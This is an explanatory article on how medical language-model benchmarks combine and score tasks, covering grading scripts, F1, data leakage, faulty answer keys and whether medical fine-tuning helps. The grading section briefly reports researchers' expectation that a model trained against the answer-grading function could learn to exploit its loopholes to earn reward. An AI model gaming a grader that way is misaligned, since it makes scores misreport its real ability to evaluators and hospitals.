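# Benchmarks for medical language models: how clinical, biomedical and general tasks are combined and scored, and what the scores miss

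## What a multi-task medical benchmark is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed scoring method, so that researchers can compare language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) on the same work. In medicine, a hospital may want a model to summarise scan reports or assign billing codes, while a pharmacologist may want it to find every drug interaction mentioned in a thousand papers. A multi-task benchmark, or suite, combines several datasets, each with its own kind of item and metric. The people who run it usually reduce the results to one number or ranking, which depends on a series of small decisions.

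### One item from source to score

CLEAR is one of the 37 datasets in MedHELM, a suite from a Stanford-led team. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample item. The source text is a clinical note with a patient's history, some of it blank (the occupation is "not on file"). The researchers put the note in a prompt, the instruction that the model receives. They ask whether the patient has a history of suicidal behaviour and tell the model to answer only with A for yes, B for no or C for uncertain, without any other text or punctuation.

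The model then produces its output, ideally a single letter. The reference, or answer on file, is B. The metric is exact match, so B earns one point and anything else earns none. The dataset score is the average over all the notes, and it is combined with 36 others into an overall result. Bedi, Cui and colleagues do this in two ways, as a plain average over the datasets and as a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, two models from early 2025, tied at a win rate of 66%, but their averages were 0.75 and 0.77.

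The single note has almost no effect on the overall average. If its dataset held 200 notes, one changed answer would move the dataset score by 0.005 and the average over 37 datasets by about 0.00014. In a dataset of 20 notes, the same answer would move both scores ten times as much.

A model's score depends partly on how the benchmark matches its output to the correct answer. Suppose the model replies, "The patient has no history of suicidal behaviour." A clinician would read that as B, but a literal exact match gives it zero. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, encountered this problem while building a suite of 30 open datasets. In early runs, models lost points for formatting on multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly. This happened most often with smaller models and medically fine-tuned ones, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called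 for a short answer. The team therefore wrote a grading function that accepts the letter, the exact wording of the option, or both, and cleans up capitals, punctuation and stray reasoning text before comparing.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 87 tasks in nine languages, instead treats a badly formatted output as invalid. It replaces the output with a random label on tasks with fixed labels and leaves it blank on extraction and free-text tasks. If there are three labels to draw from, a correct but badly formatted answer earns a third of a point on average. The same output could earn full marks, a third or nothing depending on the grading script, so part of any such score measures whether the model followed the required format.

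The reference labels may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues used the labels supplied with the original datasets. Some came from experts who read the text, others from structured fields in the patient record, and the team could not check them all. They argue that faulty labels matter little for comparing models. That is plausible if the errors affect every model's score about equally, but it doesn't make the scores a reliable measure of how often a model is right.

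### Clinical, biomedical and general text

The source text can be of very different kinds. These three invented lines all concern breathlessness:

- Clinical: "78M c/o SOB x3d, denies CP, no hx MI, ?CHF, cont Lasix."
- Biomedical: "Intravenous furosemide relieved dyspnoea in patients with acute decompensated heart failure."
- General: "He had to stop halfway up the stairs to catch his breath."

Written out, the clinical line describes a 78-year-old man who complains of three days of shortness of breath, denies chest pain, has no history of heart attack, may have congestive heart failure and should continue taking Lasix, a brand of furosemide. Of the four medical problems it names, one is present, two are absent and one is suspected, so a program that only spotted disease names would get most of the line wrong.

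The biomedical line has harder words but easier grammar. Wu and colleagues also contrast the clean, grammatical text of exams and PubMed (the main index of medical research papers) with the abbreviations, irregular layout and non-standard phrasing of hospital records. Sentence length often differs too. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Peng, Yan and Lu, 2019) lists the average sentence length of each dataset in BLUE, a 2019 suite that contains both kinds of text. Two of the clinical datasets average 10.6 and 11.9 words, while two biomedical datasets on chemicals and drugs average 34.3 and 41.7. The pattern is loose, since two other clinical datasets average about 25.

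Vocabulary causes a less visible problem. Language models split words into pieces from a fixed list, and a list compiled from everyday text has few medical entries. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021) showed that BERT, a widely used 2018 Google model trained on Wikipedia and books, breaks "naloxone" into four fragments and "acetyltransferase" into seven. They also observed that BERT models trained on clinical notes did roughly as poorly on biomedical tasks as the ordinary BERT. These models were small by present standards, but the finding is still a reason not to treat a score on PubMed abstracts as a score on hospital notes.

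Designers of medical benchmarks sometimes add tasks with no medical content to check that a model has kept its general abilities.

### Four kinds of task, and the F1 score

In question-answering tasks, the model often chooses its answer from a list. One item in MedQA, a dataset of US medical licensing questions, describes a 47-year-old man with crushing chest pain who collapses without a pulse and dies while awaiting transfer. The model must pick the most likely cause of death from four options. The reference answer is ventricular arrhythmia, an abnormal heart rhythm.

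In natural language inference (NLI), the model compares two statements and decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. In an invented example, a note reads "sats 97% on RA", where RA stands for room air, and the statement "The patient is receiving oxygen through a mask" contradicts it. For this task, BLUE uses MedNLI, a dataset of similar sentence pairs drawn from hospital records.

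Information extraction means finding named things in a text and the relations between them. ChemProt, built from PubMed abstracts, covers relations between chemicals and proteins. Peng and colleagues give the example "Citalopram protected against the RTI-76-induced inhibition of SERT binding", in which a system should recognise a relation between citalopram, an antidepressant, and SERT, the protein it acts on.

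Report generation tasks require the model to write clinical prose. In MedHELM's radiology dataset, the model receives the findings section of a report and must write the short "impression" that a radiologist would put at the end. In one item, the findings describe a 90% narrowing of an artery in the left thigh. Exact match is useless here because two competent radiologists would word the impression differently. Bedi, Cui and colleagues have three language models grade each text for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Older evaluations measure similarity to a reference text, mainly with ROUGE-L, which looks for shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language model.

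Extraction needs a metric of its own because a system can fail in two directions. Take a discharge summary that mentions ten drugs, and a model that lists eight, of which six are correct. Precision is the share of the model's findings that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the true items that it found, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

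F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by raising only one. A model that listed every drug in the pharmacy would have a recall of 1 and a precision of perhaps 0.01. The ordinary average of those is 0.505, but F1 is about 0.02.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be misleading when one answer dominates. If 95 notes in 100 record no suicidal behaviour, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses all five notes that do. Its F1 for the "yes" class is zero. When a task has several classes, benchmark designers must also choose how to combine their F1 scores. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight.

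F1 also treats a missed item and a false one as equally bad, though omitting a patient's blood thinner is quite a different mistake from adding a vitamin they don't take. The model above listed six drugs correctly, missed four and listed two wrongly. If it had missed two and listed four wrongly, with the same six correct, its F1 would still be 0.67.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

A score also depends on whether the model was fine-tuned or only prompted, and on how many examples the prompt contained. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on labelled examples, often from the same dataset as the test, while prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The usual definitions of zero-shot and few-shot prompting come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. In the zero-shot setting the model gets only a written instruction, and in the few-shot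 setting it also gets worked examples. GPT-3 was typically given a few dozen examples, while BRIDGE uses five, picked at random from outside the test set.

Wu and colleagues tested 52 models, and 51 of them scored higher with five examples in the prompt than with none. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100, and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, rose from 14.0 to 33.1. Five examples are too few to teach a model much medicine, so they more likely show it what counts as an entity, where the entity begins and ends, and how to write it down. This fits the finding that information extraction gained substantially. The examples also changed the ranking, so a claim that one model beats another on a suite is incomplete unless it states the prompting mode. DeepSeek-R1 tied with GPT-4o for first place at 44.2 without examples (zero-shot), but reached only 51.4 with them and fell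 behind Gemini.

The early suites date from the period when researchers fine-tuned models for each task. Peng and colleagues modelled BLUE on GLUE, a general English suite, and built it from ten existing datasets, four clinical and six biomedical. They fine-tuned their models on each dataset's training portion before testing, so a BLUE total mostly measures how good a starting point a model is for further training. In 2020, Gu and colleagues released BLURB, which adds question answering, a task BLUE lacked. They left out the clinical datasets because they considered clinical notes and biomedical papers too different to share a benchmark.

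Later suites test general instruction-following models, mostly without further fine-tuning. BRIDGE draws its tasks from patient records, case reports and online consultations. The MedHELM team started with a list of jobs that clinicians do, which 29 clinicians reviewed, and then looked for matching datasets. Fourteen of the 37 datasets are private, which helps keep their items out of models' training data but stops outsiders from rerunning the tests. Warner and colleagues built Medmarks entirely from open datasets so that outsiders could rerun it, and tested 61 models on it. Prompted models also have to put their answers in the right format, because they can write any text, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can only choose among the labels it was built with.

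### Why an exam score was not enough

Multi-task benchmarks combine many tasks because one exam is not enough to evaluate a medical language model, though for a while many researchers treated it as enough. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used real patient care data. Of the 519 studies, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions. Question answering was used in 84.2%, compared with 8.9% for summarisation. Only one study (0.2%) tested the assignment of billing codes, which hospitals do constantly. Accuracy was a measure in 95.4% of the studies, while 1.2% examined whether a model's confidence matched its chance of being right.

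The 5% figure is old, and newer reviews of single specialties find higher shares. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* counts 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) that used real patient data, and another 48 that do not give enough detail to tell. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reports 32%, from only 31 studies. Neither figure represents medicine as a whole, but both suggest that testing without real patient data is becoming less common, though it continues.

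Exams had two further problems. Bedi, Cui and colleagues put the best results on MedQA at about 99%, which leaves almost no room to tell good models apart. Exam writers also do part of the clinician's work by picking out the relevant facts, stating them clearly and including the right answer among the options.

Wu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on a dataset of licensing questions and 44.2 on BRIDGE, a gap they call sobering. The gap is hard to interpret because the 92 is a percentage of correct choices, while the 44.2 averages accuracy, strict F1 and a word-overlap score that can be low even for a sound summary if it uses different words. There is also no human baseline to show how a careful doctor would score. The scores by task type are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 reached 87.6 on natural language inference and 9.9 on assigning standard medical codes, both the best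 zero-shot results of any model tested. The 9.9 is the most relevant score for a hospital that wants help with coding.

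## Which tasks go into a benchmark, and why

A benchmark suite can reveal weaknesses only in the kinds of tasks it includes. BRIDGE includes medical coding, so it could show that DeepSeek-R1 does poorly at it, with a score of 9.9. BLUE and BLURB have no coding tasks, so a model could rank first on either without being able to assign billing codes.

Many datasets go into a benchmark because they are already available. Peng and colleagues filled BLUE with datasets that researchers knew from shared competitions, and for BLURB, Gu and colleagues gave priority to datasets from recent papers so that they could compare models directly. Both reasons are sensible, but they limit the suites to what earlier researchers chose to label. Five of BLURB's 13 datasets test whether a model can find names in abstracts, such as those of chemicals, diseases and genes, and only two test question answering. By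 contrast, Bedi, Cui and colleagues built 13 new benchmarks for MedHELM, mostly for work that existing datasets neglected.

| Suite | Contents | Main way of sorting | Data access | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 10 datasets, 4 clinical and 6 biomedical | Language task | Existing research datasets | BERT-era models, 2018–2019 |
| BLURB | 13 biomedical datasets | Language task | Public | BERT-type models, 2018–2020 |
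| BRIDGE | 87 tasks from 59 datasets, nine languages | Language task | Open or on request | 95 models, the newest from late 2025 |
| MedHELM | 37 benchmarks | Clinical job | 16 public, 7 gated, 14 private | 9 models, 2024 to early 2025 |
| Medmarks | 30 benchmarks | How graders can check the answer | All open | 61 models, the newest from early 2026 |

"Gated" means that a researcher must apply for access, usually by signing an agreement on the use of patient data.

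### Hospital notes and research papers

A benchmark's total score can hide opposite changes in its clinical and biomedical tasks, as an experiment by Peng and colleagues shows. They trained BERT further on PubMed abstracts, then trained a second version on the abstracts plus about 500 million words of notes from MIMIC-III, a large database of de-identified hospital records. They fine-tuned and tested both versions in the same way on BLUE's ten datasets. The version trained with the notes scored 0.3 to 2.0 points higher on each of the four clinical datasets, but lower on four of the six biomedical ones. On ChemProt, the chemical–protein dataset, the score fell from 72.5 to 69.2. The total barely changed, from 82.2 to 82.3.

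The hospital notes raised the clinical average by about 1.5 points and lowered the biomedical average by 0.7, but the total score doesn't show either change. The biomedical average includes a 2.3-point gain on BIOSSES, a similarity test with only 20 sentence pairs and unstable results. Without BIOSSES, the biomedical loss is 1.3 points.

Gu and colleagues' evidence for BLURB's split includes results from ClinicalBERT, which other researchers had made by taking BioBERT, a model trained on PubMed text, and training it further on hospital notes. ClinicalBERT scored 77.3 on BLURB, compared with 80.3 for BioBERT and 76.1 for ordinary BERT. The extra training seems to have lowered the score by three points, though ClinicalBERT may not have been built from exactly the same release of BioBERT that was tested.

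BLURB averages its scores by task type, and question answering accounts for about three quarters of the gap between BioBERT and ClinicalBERT. The average there drops from 72.2 to 58.8, based on two small test sets of 500 and 140 questions. ClinicalBERT loses less than two points on finding names and does slightly better than BioBERT on sentence similarity. The total does show a clinical model doing poorly on biomedical tasks, but mainly because of yes-or-no questions about abstracts.

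The two studies provide strong evidence for scoring the two kinds of text separately, but weaker evidence for putting them in separate suites, because one suite could include both and report a total for each. BLURB has no score for hospital text, so a hospital that picks a model by its BLURB rank is relying entirely on PubMed results.

### Sorting by language task or by clinical job

Wu and colleagues restricted BRIDGE to text from real patient care and excluded textbooks, social media and any dataset with fewer than 200 samples. They sorted the tasks into eight types by what the model has to do with the text, such as classifying it, extracting events from it or summarising it. This grouping helps developers because a model that classifies notes well but extracts little from them has a fairly specific fault, and they know what kind of training examples to add.

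The suite's results can also be broken down by language, medical specialty or stage of care, but those breakdowns are harder to interpret. Of the 87 tasks, 35 are in English, 16 in Chinese and 14 in Spanish, while French, Norwegian and Portuguese have three each. Scores differ greatly by type of task, so if a language's three tasks are of easy types, models will look good at that language. A fair comparison would need the same tasks in every language.

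Bedi, Cui and colleagues instead grouped MedHELM's tasks by the kind of work involved, which is closer to how a hospital manager would choose a model. Their scheme has five categories: clinical decision support, note generation, patient communication, research assistance and administration. These are divided into 22 subcategories and 121 tasks, such as "generate discharge summaries" and "process referrals". Working with one clinician, the team drafted the list from tasks in an earlier review. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties assigned each subcategory to a category, and their choices matched the team's 96.7% of the time. They rated the list's coverage at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments, after which the team added 23 tasks and one subcategory.

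The survey is good evidence that the headings make sense to clinicians, but they were judging a list of jobs, so it doesn't show that the datasets under the headings represent the work. Every subcategory has at least one benchmark, but 15 of the 22 have exactly one, so the score for each of those areas of work is the score on a single dataset. Three of the five administrative benchmarks are about referring patients, so a low score for administration is weak evidence of how well a model schedules staff or manages stock, which are also on the list of tasks.

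The nine models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on writing notes and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Bedi, Cui and colleagues suggest that models are naturally better at free text, and that administrative work may use data missing from their training. Both could be true, but the grading also differs. A jury of language models grades all six note-writing benchmarks, while all five administrative ones use exact match or F1. The jury's ratings were also generous in places, averaging between 4.74 and 4.97 out of 5 for clarity. Lenient grading of notes and strict grading of administrative tasks could produce much of the gap.

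The teams behind the two suites also disagree about how much of each comes from real patient records, and the lists of datasets are a better guide than either team's description of the other's suite. Bedi, Cui and colleagues write that BRIDGE does not use real-world patient records, but Wu and colleagues trace 68 of its 87 tasks to hospital notes or case reports. Wu and colleagues in turn describe MedHELM as having limited amounts of record data, although 12 of its 13 new benchmarks come from patient records. The BRIDGE count is a little generous because it includes case reports, which describe real patients but are written for publication, so their prose is closer to a PubMed article than to a ward note.

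Warner and colleagues divided Medmarks into a part with answers that a program can verify, such as a letter or a number, and a part with open-ended answers that need language models as graders. The choice of tasks affected which model ranked first. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the verifiable part but eighth of twelve on the open-ended part, while GPT-5.2 went from fifth to first.

### Private, gated and open data

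Test items can leak into a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce that answer, and its score then overstates how well it would do with a new patient. Leakage can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web in bulk and anything posted there may end up in it.

Keeping the data private is the most direct protection. MedHELM's 14 private benchmarks include records from Stanford's hospital system, counselling data from India and care plans from Nigeria. Outsiders can submit a model, and the team runs it in a secure environment and publishes the scores. But they can't check the items for wrong answers, and they depend on the benchmark's owner to keep running it. Running the whole suite costs an estimated 805 to 1,850 US dollars per model.

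Medmarks avoids these problems by using only open data, and Warner and colleagues exclude even gated datasets. Privacy law and hospital policy restrict most real patient notes to people who sign an agreement, so this rule excludes everything built on MIMIC. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining tasks are weighted heavily towards exams and single questions. Some of the patient documents are synthetic, including the long case files in LongHealth and the notes in MEDEC, which tests error detection. Using only open data therefore makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic and also leaves its items exposed.

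Eight of the Medmarks datasets also have a training portion, which the team packaged so that developers can train models on it directly. MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, has 182,822 training questions and 4,180 test questions. Training on the first set and testing on the second is legitimate, but the result belongs with the fine-tuned scores of the BLUE period. Comparing it with the score of a model that was never trained on those exams is misleading.

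BRIDGE falls between the two. Its datasets are either open or available through a standard request, and developers can also submit a model without handling the data. Gated access lets outside researchers check the work while keeping the notes off the open web, but it relies on everyone with access following the agreement.

### How to look for leaked items

Wu and colleagues tested whether BRIDGE's test items had leaked into models' training data by asking the models to continue them. They cut each text after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads, and asked for the next five tokens each time. They counted an item as potentially leaked if the model reproduced the original five tokens exactly at three or more of the five cuts. By this test, most of BRIDGE's tasks did not appear to have been in the training data.

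The test works because an unfamiliar note can continue in many ways. After "The patient is a 64-year-old man who presented with", a model might produce "chest pain", but it is unlikely to produce the note's exact wording three times unless it was trained on the note. Stock phrases weaken the inference, because a model can continue a standard opening without having memorized it. Passing is some evidence against word-for-word copying, but the test can miss other leaks. It covers only the opening of each text, and a model may have learned from a note without being able to reproduce it. It also checks only for leaks of the item's text, and a leaked answer is more damaging.

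A model can also benefit from familiar material even when no test data has leaked into its training. MeLLaMA, a medical version of Llama, led the medical models on radiology in an earlier round of BRIDGE. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because its developers had trained it on a large collection of radiology reports. Knowing the style of one hospital's reports is a real skill, but it may not carry over to another hospital's.

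Bedi, Cui and colleagues propose a different check, comparing scores on public data with scores on private data. A large drop on the private data would be a warning. In MedHELM, however, the private benchmarks often involve different work, such as deciding on referrals, and a model might do worse because that work is harder. A better comparison would pair each public dataset with new, unpublished items of the same kind, so that a gap between the two scores would be much harder to explain by difficulty.

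### What general tasks are for

The five suites above include no general tasks, such as writing a short program or solving a school maths problem. In a medical benchmark, such tasks are mainly useful for detecting abilities that a model loses when developers train it further on medical text, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The new training changes the same weights that store the old skills, so the model can lose skills that the new examples don't exercise. A model that knows more cardiology but no longer sticks to a requested format, or can't use a calculator, may be less useful to a hospital than before.

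While testing something else, Warner and colleagues found a medical model that had probably lost an ability during its additional training. They ran models on MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical calculations such as scoring the severity of organ failure from a patient's notes, with and without a calculator and a tool for running code. Baichuan M3, a medical model built on the general model Qwen3 235B, did worse with the tools than without them on 77 questions, and on 96% of those it never called a tool. Warner and colleagues infer that it lost the ability to call tools. This is plausible but uncertain, because Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, a general model, also made no call on 86% of the questions where it did worse.

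A proper test runs the same general tasks on the medical model and the model it was trained from, and reports medical and general scores separately. Suppose a base model scores 60 on medical tasks and 80 on general ones, and after medical training it scores 66 and 74. Both versions average 70, so the average hides that the model gained medical ability but lost general ability, which the general tasks were included to detect.

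Researchers also use general benchmarks to test whether a model's general ranking predicts its medical one. If it did, hospitals could avoid paying for a medical suite. Bedi, Cui and colleagues compared MedHELM with two general rankings and concluded that it does not. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile to the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th, while DeepSeek R1 stayed near the top.

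These drops are less dramatic than they look. MedHELM ranked nine models, so a percentile of 44 means sixth place and 56 means fifth. No ranking of nine models yields percentiles of 86 or 80, so the general figures must come from a different and probably larger field. A model's percentile can fall just because it is ranked against fewer, stronger models. Among the three models that MedHELM singles out, the only change in order is that GPT-4o moves ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the medical tasks. A better test would rank the same models on general and medical benchmarks and measure how well the two orders agree. The current figures justify checking a model on medical tasks before buying it, but they don't establish that general rankings are a poor guide.

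### Does medical fine-tuning help?

In the BERT period, training on medical text clearly improved performance on biomedical tasks. PubMedBERT, which Gu and colleagues trained from scratch on PubMed abstracts, scored 81.2 on BLURB, against 76.1 for ordinary BERT. RoBERTa, a general model with several times as much training text, reached only 76.5, so adding more general text did not make up for the lack of medical text.

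The evidence conflicts for the large models that followed. Dada and colleagues (2025) tested twelve medically adapted models on six clinical tasks and found that most did worse than the general models they came from. Wu and colleagues compared more models and similarly found that most medical versions failed to beat their general counterparts. Warner and colleagues tested six newer medical models, leaving out older ones as outdated, and mostly found gains.

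Some of the disagreement comes from unequal comparisons. In BRIDGE, the medical model Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical scored 33.4 and the general Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 39.1. The medical model builds on the older Llama 3, so the gap reflects both its medical training and its weaker base model. Pairs that share a base model show the effect of medical training more clearly. In the table below, BRIDGE scores are averages out of 100, with no worked examples in the prompt, and Medmarks scores are win rates from 0 to 1.

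| Medical model | General base model | Where tested | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | BRIDGE | 29.0 | 20.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | BRIDGE | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | BRIDGE | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Medmarks, verifiable | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Medmarks, verifiable | 0.321 | 0.378 |
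| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | Medmarks, verifiable | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | Medmarks, verifiable | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | Medmarks, open-ended | 0.516 | 0.568 |

The model with the large loss is a version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, while those that gained are medical models from 2025 and early 2026. MedGemma 27B is the useful case because both teams compared it with the same base model, and both found that it scored higher. In BRIDGE, though, its lead is under one point and could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The AntAngelMed gain is also uncertain, because another table in Warner and colleagues gives 0.487 for its base model and 0.489 for AntAngelMed, which would be almost no improvement.

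The contents of the suites probably matter too. Much of Medmarks resembles the exams and question sets that developers often use to train medical models. BRIDGE has more tasks that involve extracting and coding information from untidy records, while most medical models learned from textbooks and papers, as Wu and colleagues point out. They also note that Meditron, an earlier medical model, was trained and tested only on multiple-choice questions. Its 70B version scored 15.7 on BRIDGE without examples and 32.1 with five, which suggests that it had trouble following the task, in addition to any lack of medical knowledge. General instruction-following tasks would probably have shown this problem.

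On balance, the evidence suggests that recent medical training helps modestly, mainly on questions and written answers, with little sign yet of a benefit on hospital records. The benefit can also be short-lived, because newer general models can catch up. Baichuan M2, a medical model built on Qwen2.5 32B, scored 0.552 on the verifiable part of Medmarks, compared with 0.500 for its base, though some of that lead may come from its training in step-by-step reasoning, which the base lacked. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 0.559. Baichuan M2 was still ahead on the open-ended part, by 0.476 to 0.413.

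## Question answering scored against an answer key

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest medical tasks to score, because each answer can be checked against a key. Many claims about how much medicine a language model knows cite results from three such datasets, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The best models now answer almost every MedQA question correctly. Researchers have responded with harder datasets, such as MedXpertQA, and with tests of whether correct answers really show medical knowledge.

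### Where the questions come from

MedQA contains licensing-exam questions from the United States (12,723, in English), mainland China (34,251) and Taiwan (14,123). A quoted MedQA score usually refers to the US part, which Warner and colleagues also use in Medmarks. Almost all the US questions describe a patient and take several steps to answer. Only about 2% test a single fact, compared with about 70% of the Chinese-language questions. The dataset came with textbooks that a program could search for evidence, but today's models usually answer without them.

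MedMCQA has about 194,000 questions from two Indian medical entrance exams, from 1991 to 2022, and from mock tests that medical professionals wrote. The questions span 21 subjects, and many are one line long.

PubMedQA tests reading more than medical knowledge. It uses PubMed abstracts whose titles are questions, such as "Does early physiotherapy shorten hospital stay after hip replacement?" (an invented example). The model gets the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe from the reported results. People labelled 1,000 of these questions by hand, and 500 of those questions form the test set. PubMedQA also includes extra training questions converted automatically from ordinary titles.

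| Dataset | Source | Choices | Questions scored in Medmarks | Score from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US licensing exams | 4 | 1,270 | 25% |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams and mock tests | 4 | 4,180 | 25% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 3 | 500 | 33% |
| MedXpertQA (text part) | Expert-level questions in 17 specialties | about 10 | 2,460 | about 10% |

The metric for all four is accuracy, the share of right answers. The precision of a score depends on the number of questions in the test. A score of 90% on 1,270 questions has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, while 75% on PubMedQA's 500 questions has a margin of nearly 4 points.

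Guessing also makes the scores hard to compare across datasets. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance of a lucky guess. Rearranged, this gives:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The models in Medmarks averaged 0.784 on MedQA and about 0.237 on MedXpertQA. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 71% of the answers on the first and 15% on the second. Both estimates are probably too high, because a model that can rule out one or two options guesses better than chance.

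### From a reply to a grade

Warner and colleagues wrote a grading function that tries several rules in order, to stop models losing points over formatting. It looks for the bare letter, then for the letter followed by the option's text, then for an answer near a phrase such as "the answer is". If those fail, it looks for the letter near the end of the reply, skipping phrases like "not C". Finally, it looks for the option's exact wording in the first or last sentence.

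Suppose the right answer is C, ventricular arrhythmia. These invented replies would get the following grades:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "C" | Right |
| "c) Ventricular arrhythmia" | Right |
| "A rupture is possible, but the answer is C." | Right |
| "Ventricular arrhythmia is the most likely cause." | Right |
| "B. Ventricular arrhythmia" | Wrong, because the letter and the text disagree |
| A long paragraph that names ventricular arrhythmia only in the middle | Wrong, because no rule looks there |

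Another team could reasonably grade the last two the other way. This matters most when comparing small or medically fine-tuned models. If two papers use different grading functions, a gap of a few points between such models may have nothing to do with medical knowledge. Warner and colleagues also expect more loopholes to appear when developers use the function for training, because a model can learn to exploit whatever earns the reward.

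### A perfect score on MedQA

In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin became the first model to answer every MedQA question correctly, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. OpenEvidence makes an AI tool that answers clinicians' medical questions.

OpenEvidence advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, as Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering*. An independent study in *Nature Medicine* later gave its tool 89.6% on licensing-exam questions and Gemini 97.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The two results may involve different models and questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenEvidence objected that general models had already seen the benchmark questions and their answers. Kucharski asks whether the company would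 have dismissed the exam as unrealistic if its tool had done badly. If the questions have leaked, a high score is suspect for every model, including OpenEvidence's.

A perfect score is also odd because some of the questions are faulty. Warner and colleagues had a practising physician review samples from four datasets. In one MedQA question, the test-taker has to say what else a woman who is embarrassed about her nails is likely to have, but the dataset doesn't include the photograph the question refers to. If Darwin was tested on questions like this, it matched the key without the evidence a doctor would need, perhaps by using clues in the options or by having seen the question before.

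Another question that the physician rejected refers to a missing heart tracing, but a doctor could still make a good guess at the treatment. The question describes a man with chest pain, a fast irregular pulse and very low blood pressure, and those signs suggest a dangerous rhythm that needs an electric shock.

Some MedMCQA questions are worse. One reads only "Concentration of tropicamide" (an eye drop that widens the pupil) and has four numbers without units as its options. Another has the option letters A to D with no text after them. In CareQA, a set of Spanish exam questions, the keyed treatment for an infected swelling is surgical drainage, but the physician noted that the patient should also have antibiotics. The faulty PubMedQA examples include "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" This seems to come from the automatic conversion of titles into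 questions, so the problem may not affect the 500 hand-labelled questions that most people score models on.

Warner and colleagues give examples of faulty questions but no error rate. Even a small error rate matters when scores are near 100%. The difference between 98% and 100% on MedQA is about 25 questions, and if a similar number are faulty, the ranking of the top models depends partly on which ones match mistakes in the answer key.

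MedXpertQA leaves more room for improvement. It was the hardest dataset in the verifiable part of Medmarks, and large models averaged about 0.29 on it. That average is from May 2026 and excludes the biggest labs' commercial models, so the best current scores could be well above it.

### Shuffling and replacing the options

A model's score shouldn't depend on whether the correct answer is option A or option D. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice datasets once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled, then measured the gap between the best and worst runs. Smaller models tended to have larger gaps.

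On M-ARC, a set of 100 questions designed to catch inflexible reasoning, Grok 4's gap was 11 points with shuffling but only 2 when the team repeated the test in a fixed order. The gap fell from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two or three answers out of 100 can easily change by chance, so among the leading models, only Grok 4's result is clear evidence of an order effect.

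The team also compared four-option and five-option versions of Medbullets, another set of exam-style questions. Adding a fifth option inevitably lowers accuracy somewhat, because guessing gets harder. A model that can answer 70% of the questions and guesses the rest would fall from 77.5% to 76%. Some models fell much further, which suggests that the extra wrong option led them to miss questions they had been getting right. Small models were again the most affected.

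A harsher test replaces the right option with "none of the above". A model that picks the most plausible option will get the question wrong, while one that works out the answer first should notice that it is missing. Med-HALT, one of the Medmarks datasets, includes a test of this kind. When Warner and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss models more time to reason, scores rose on almost every dataset, but not on this test or PubMedQA. More reasoning apparently doesn't make these models more likely to reject every option. This weakness may have little to do with medical knowledge, since "none of the above" is rarely the right answer in the exams that models learn from.

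### The *Nature Medicine* stress test

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out how models reach their answers. It tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that come with a medical image. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026, but the figures below are from the preprint.

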